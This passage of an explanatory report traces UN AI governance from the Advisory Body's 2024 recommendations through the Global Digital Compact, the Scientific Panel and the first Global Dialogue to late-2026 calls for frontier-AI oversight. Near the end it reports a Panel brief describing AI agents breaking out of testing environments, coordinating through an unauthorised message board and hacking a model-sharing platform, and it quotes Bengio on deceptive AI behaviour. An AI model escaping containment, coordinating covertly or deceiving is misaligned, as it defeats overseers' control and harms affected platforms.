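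Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, raised a different objection in Asia Times. The members had stated that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. Assaad replied that this was true of some systems but not of AI in general, and that such language could shift responsibility away from the people who design AI. The members' statement is reasonable for large language models, but AI also includes much simpler systems. Assaad also wanted more detail about particular applications, which general-purpose institutions could not supply by themselves.

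### Dignum's comments on the report

Dignum commented on the report eight days after its publication, in *Umeå researcher in new UN report on AI* (Olsson, 2024). She said it was "urgent to work together internationally" to address current shortcomings, especially in human rights, fairness and risk reduction. She acknowledged that a global governance structure could be difficult to create, and stressed the importance of dialogue for countries and regions to find common solutions.

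Dignum drew attention to the report's warning that a few companies and countries controlled the development of AI. Olsson also described her concern that most governance initiatives came from a small group of countries and companies, leaving much of the world, especially the global South, underrepresented. The count of 118 countries is evidence only about control over the rules for AI, while the proposals on computing power, skills and data deal more directly with the separate problem of control over the technology.

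Dignum said that AI could worsen inequalities without the right governance, but she also warned against "letting the fear of risks prevent us from using AI for good purposes". She wanted a global network for AI development so that everyone could share in benefits such as better healthcare and education. She had called for a similar balance when she joined the Advisory Body, and its interim report had similarly warned about "missed uses".

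She did not comment on the decision against creating an AI agency. In 2023 she preferred connecting existing institutions, which suggests that she would have been comfortable with the decision.

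## From the Global Digital Compact to working institutions, 2024 to 2026

The Advisory Body's proposals now depended on governments. On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a set of political commitments on digital technology, not a treaty, and one of its objectives is better international governance of AI. Governments promised to carry it out while "respecting national policies and priorities".

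Governments negotiated the Compact while the Advisory Body's members were still writing their final report, and adopted the Compact three days after the report came out. Similar wording in the two documents is therefore weak evidence that the report influenced the Compact. Negotiators could have taken ideas from the interim report or from the draft that leaked in July 2024, but both groups could also have drawn on proposals already circulating at the UN. The only explicit reference to the Advisory Body in the AI provisions reproduced online by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is to its proposal for a global fund, in a paragraph on financing.

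### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What governments agreed in the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To establish a Scientific Panel within the UN | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue | To start a Global Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, with no set frequency | Adopted, with details left for later |
| Standards exchange | To call on standards organisations to work together | Weakened |
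| Capacity-building network | To encourage partnerships and use existing UN mechanisms | Weakened |
| Global fund | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Deferred |
| Framework for training data | To promote cooperation on data sets | Absent from the AI provisions |
| AI office | To ask the Secretary-General to propose an office for digital cooperation in general | Replaced by a broader office |

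Governments created the two bodies that would study and discuss AI, but did not commit to the proposals that would have moved money to poorer countries or set common terms for data.

In the Compact, governments asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposed global fund into account, but did not promise to create a fund or pay into one. They also named the Joint SDG Fund as one channel for digital investment, though it was far smaller than the fund the Advisory Body had in mind.

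Guterres delivered the options in July 2025 in his report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The aim was to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. This is close to the Advisory Body's idea of putting a floor under the AI divide. The UN's progress tracker marks the milestone as completed in the entry *Objective 5.9*, but the milestone was only the submission of the report, so its completion is not evidence that any money followed.

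On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which ended with leaders calling on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most advanced AI, to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Advisory Body had made a similar proposal two years earlier.

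The UN made more progress on the office. The Compact called for a body that would absorb the technology envoy's office and coordinate digital work across the UN. By February 2025 the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies was collecting views on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and in September 2026 it held *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, a day of events on AI science, policy and capacity. Its remit also includes digital public infrastructure, so it is not the dedicated AI office the members had recommended, though it does some of the same work.

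### The AI Policy Lab's submission

The Compact contained little about how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work. Governments left that to a further negotiation led by Spain and Costa Rica. Consultations with member states took place on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and with other interested groups on 18 February, according to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

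Dignum contributed from outside in February 2025, when she and three colleagues, Frank Dignum, Maja Fjaestad and Jason Tucker, answered a UN questionnaire on behalf of the AI Policy Lab. They asked for a panel of 35 to 50 experts, a scientific advisory board to review its work, and an independent ethics committee to oversee the selection of members. A quarter or half of the members would change every two to four years. The panel would publish annual reports, quarterly guides to good practice and rapid briefings on urgent developments, and could give advice without being asked.

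Some of these requests went well beyond the final report, which proposed that the panel mostly collect and explain existing research. Dignum and her co-authors also wanted the panel to audit AI safety frameworks, evaluate governments' policies and act as an "AI Accountability Board". In that role, independent experts would examine and resolve disputes over matters such as discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

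The two roles are hard to combine. A company has less reason to share information with scientists who may later rule against it, and a ruling achieves little unless the parties have agreed to accept it. The submission does not explain where the authority to settle disputes would come from.

The four authors wanted the Global Dialogue to hold an annual summit and regional and thematic meetings, and to produce concrete results such as global principles, risk standards and ways of monitoring progress. They also asked the UN for fixed annual funding, so that the new bodies would not depend on fluctuating contributions from member states. They wrote the submission together, so it is impossible to tell which requests were Dignum's own.

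### The modalities resolution

The General Assembly settled the rules on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

| | Final report, September 2024 | AI Policy Lab, February 2025 | Modalities resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50 volunteers | 35 to 50 experts, replaced in stages | 40 experts, for three years |
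| Selection | Nominations by governments and by experts themselves | Open nominations, public consultation and an ethics committee | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints |
| Panel's output | Annual survey, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports | Annual reports, quarterly guides, rapid briefings and audits | One annual report, with thematic briefs as needed |
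| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | Annual summit, plus regional and thematic meetings | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Military AI | AI office to focus on civilian uses | No request to exclude it | Outside the scope of both bodies |
| AI incidents | Governments could report them at the dialogue | No specific proposal | No provision |
| Support | A new AI office | Fixed annual UN funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

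The resolution matches the AI Policy Lab's submission on several points, including the approximate size of the Scientific Panel, its working groups and its link to the Global Dialogue. But the size and the link were already in the final report. The resolution leaves out all of the submission's most distinctive requests: the accountability board, the audits, the ethics committee, the staged replacement of members and the fixed funding. It requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but no independent committee checks these disclosures.

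The resolution requires the Panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe what a policy would probably do but should not tell governments to adopt it. This rules out the policy recommendations Dignum and her co-authors had wanted. The IPCC, the Panel's model, works under a similar rule. The Panel is more independent in one respect, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line but have no such power over the Panel's report.

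The text changed during the negotiation. The explicit exclusion of military AI appeared in a draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Under the draft of 17 July, which the UN published, governments would have negotiated a declaration on their priorities for AI governance. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". Governments also added a line giving "due consideration" to their nominees for the Panel, and a limit of two Panel members of the same nationality.

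The military exclusion is a serious limit, because it covers one of the experts' main worries in the Advisory Body's 2024 survey.

Incident sharing was not kept as a separate function. Governments may exchange "lessons learned" at the Dialogue, so they could describe incidents there, but they have no agreed definition of an incident and no procedure for reporting one.

### The vote on the Scientific Panel

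In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had recommended. Their term ends on 11 February 2029. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

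Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a coalition of developing countries) and China, regretted the vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. The United Kingdom supported the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

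The US charge that the resolution regulates AI does not fit the text, since the Panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue can only discuss it. Whether AI belongs within the UN's mandate is more a matter of political judgement. Even so, the US representative listed human rights among the UN's core missions, and the resolution assigns that subject, among others, to the Dialogue.

Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee because of his links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The UN's *Panel Members* lists him as a managing director at Sberbank. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The resolution requires all members to keep disclosing their interests but does not specify which interests would disqualify someone.

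Dignum is not on the Panel, and neither are the Advisory Body's co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika, or its co-rapporteurs, Schaake and Bremmer. Dignum does not appear to have commented publicly on the Panel or the Dialogue in 2026, so the 2025 submission is the clearest record of what she wanted from them.

### The Panel's first report

The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, at a meeting where the EU (2026) welcomed their appointment. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

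The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. According to the UN press release (2026), the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

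Bengio gave a stronger warning, saying that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and that scientists could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users. Gill, by then the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, emphasised inequality, saying that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

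In September the Panel followed the report with a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Respondents to the Advisory Body's 2024 survey had placed unintended autonomous actions among the areas that concerned them least.

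The brief shows that the Panel can respond to events within about two months, faster than an annual report would allow. But it still depends on what companies choose to disclose.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the meeting. According to a UN notice (2026), six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions, and the programme covered AI's opportunities, divides between countries, safety and human rights. The Panel presented its findings.

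All member states could attend. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that companies, researchers and civil society groups could also take part, subject to registration rules that may differ between sessions. This partly addresses the organisation's earlier fear that a UN process would leave civil society out, though groups admitted to one session are not guaranteed a place at the next.

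Under the modalities resolution, the formal outcome of each Dialogue is a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The more ambitious attempt to find common understandings comes after the second Dialogue, which will be held in New York in 2027. Governments will then review the Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

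The Dialogue therefore achieved the universal participation the Advisory Body had wanted, but its practical purpose is less clear. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, asked what the UN should do with the forum, given that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

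### New calls for oversight in late 2026

The Center on International Cooperation reported that governments mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing frontier models, the most advanced ones, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

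The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counted 21 countries behind the call. The published list has leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, so the 21st may be the Commission or a country that joined later. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not. Without them, such an institution could set standards but would struggle to verify compliance in the countries where it matters most.

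The appeal revived the ideas of an agency, which the Advisory Body had set aside in 2024, and of incident sharing, which the modalities resolution had left out. Two days later, at a Security Council meeting on AI, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted rapid incident reporting. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

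Kratsios's position does not rule out all cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation also described a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two governments dealt directly with each other on a task the Advisory Body had wanted to open to every country.

At the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres went further than the Advisory Body by asking member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so his successor will have to pursue the framework with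 governments.
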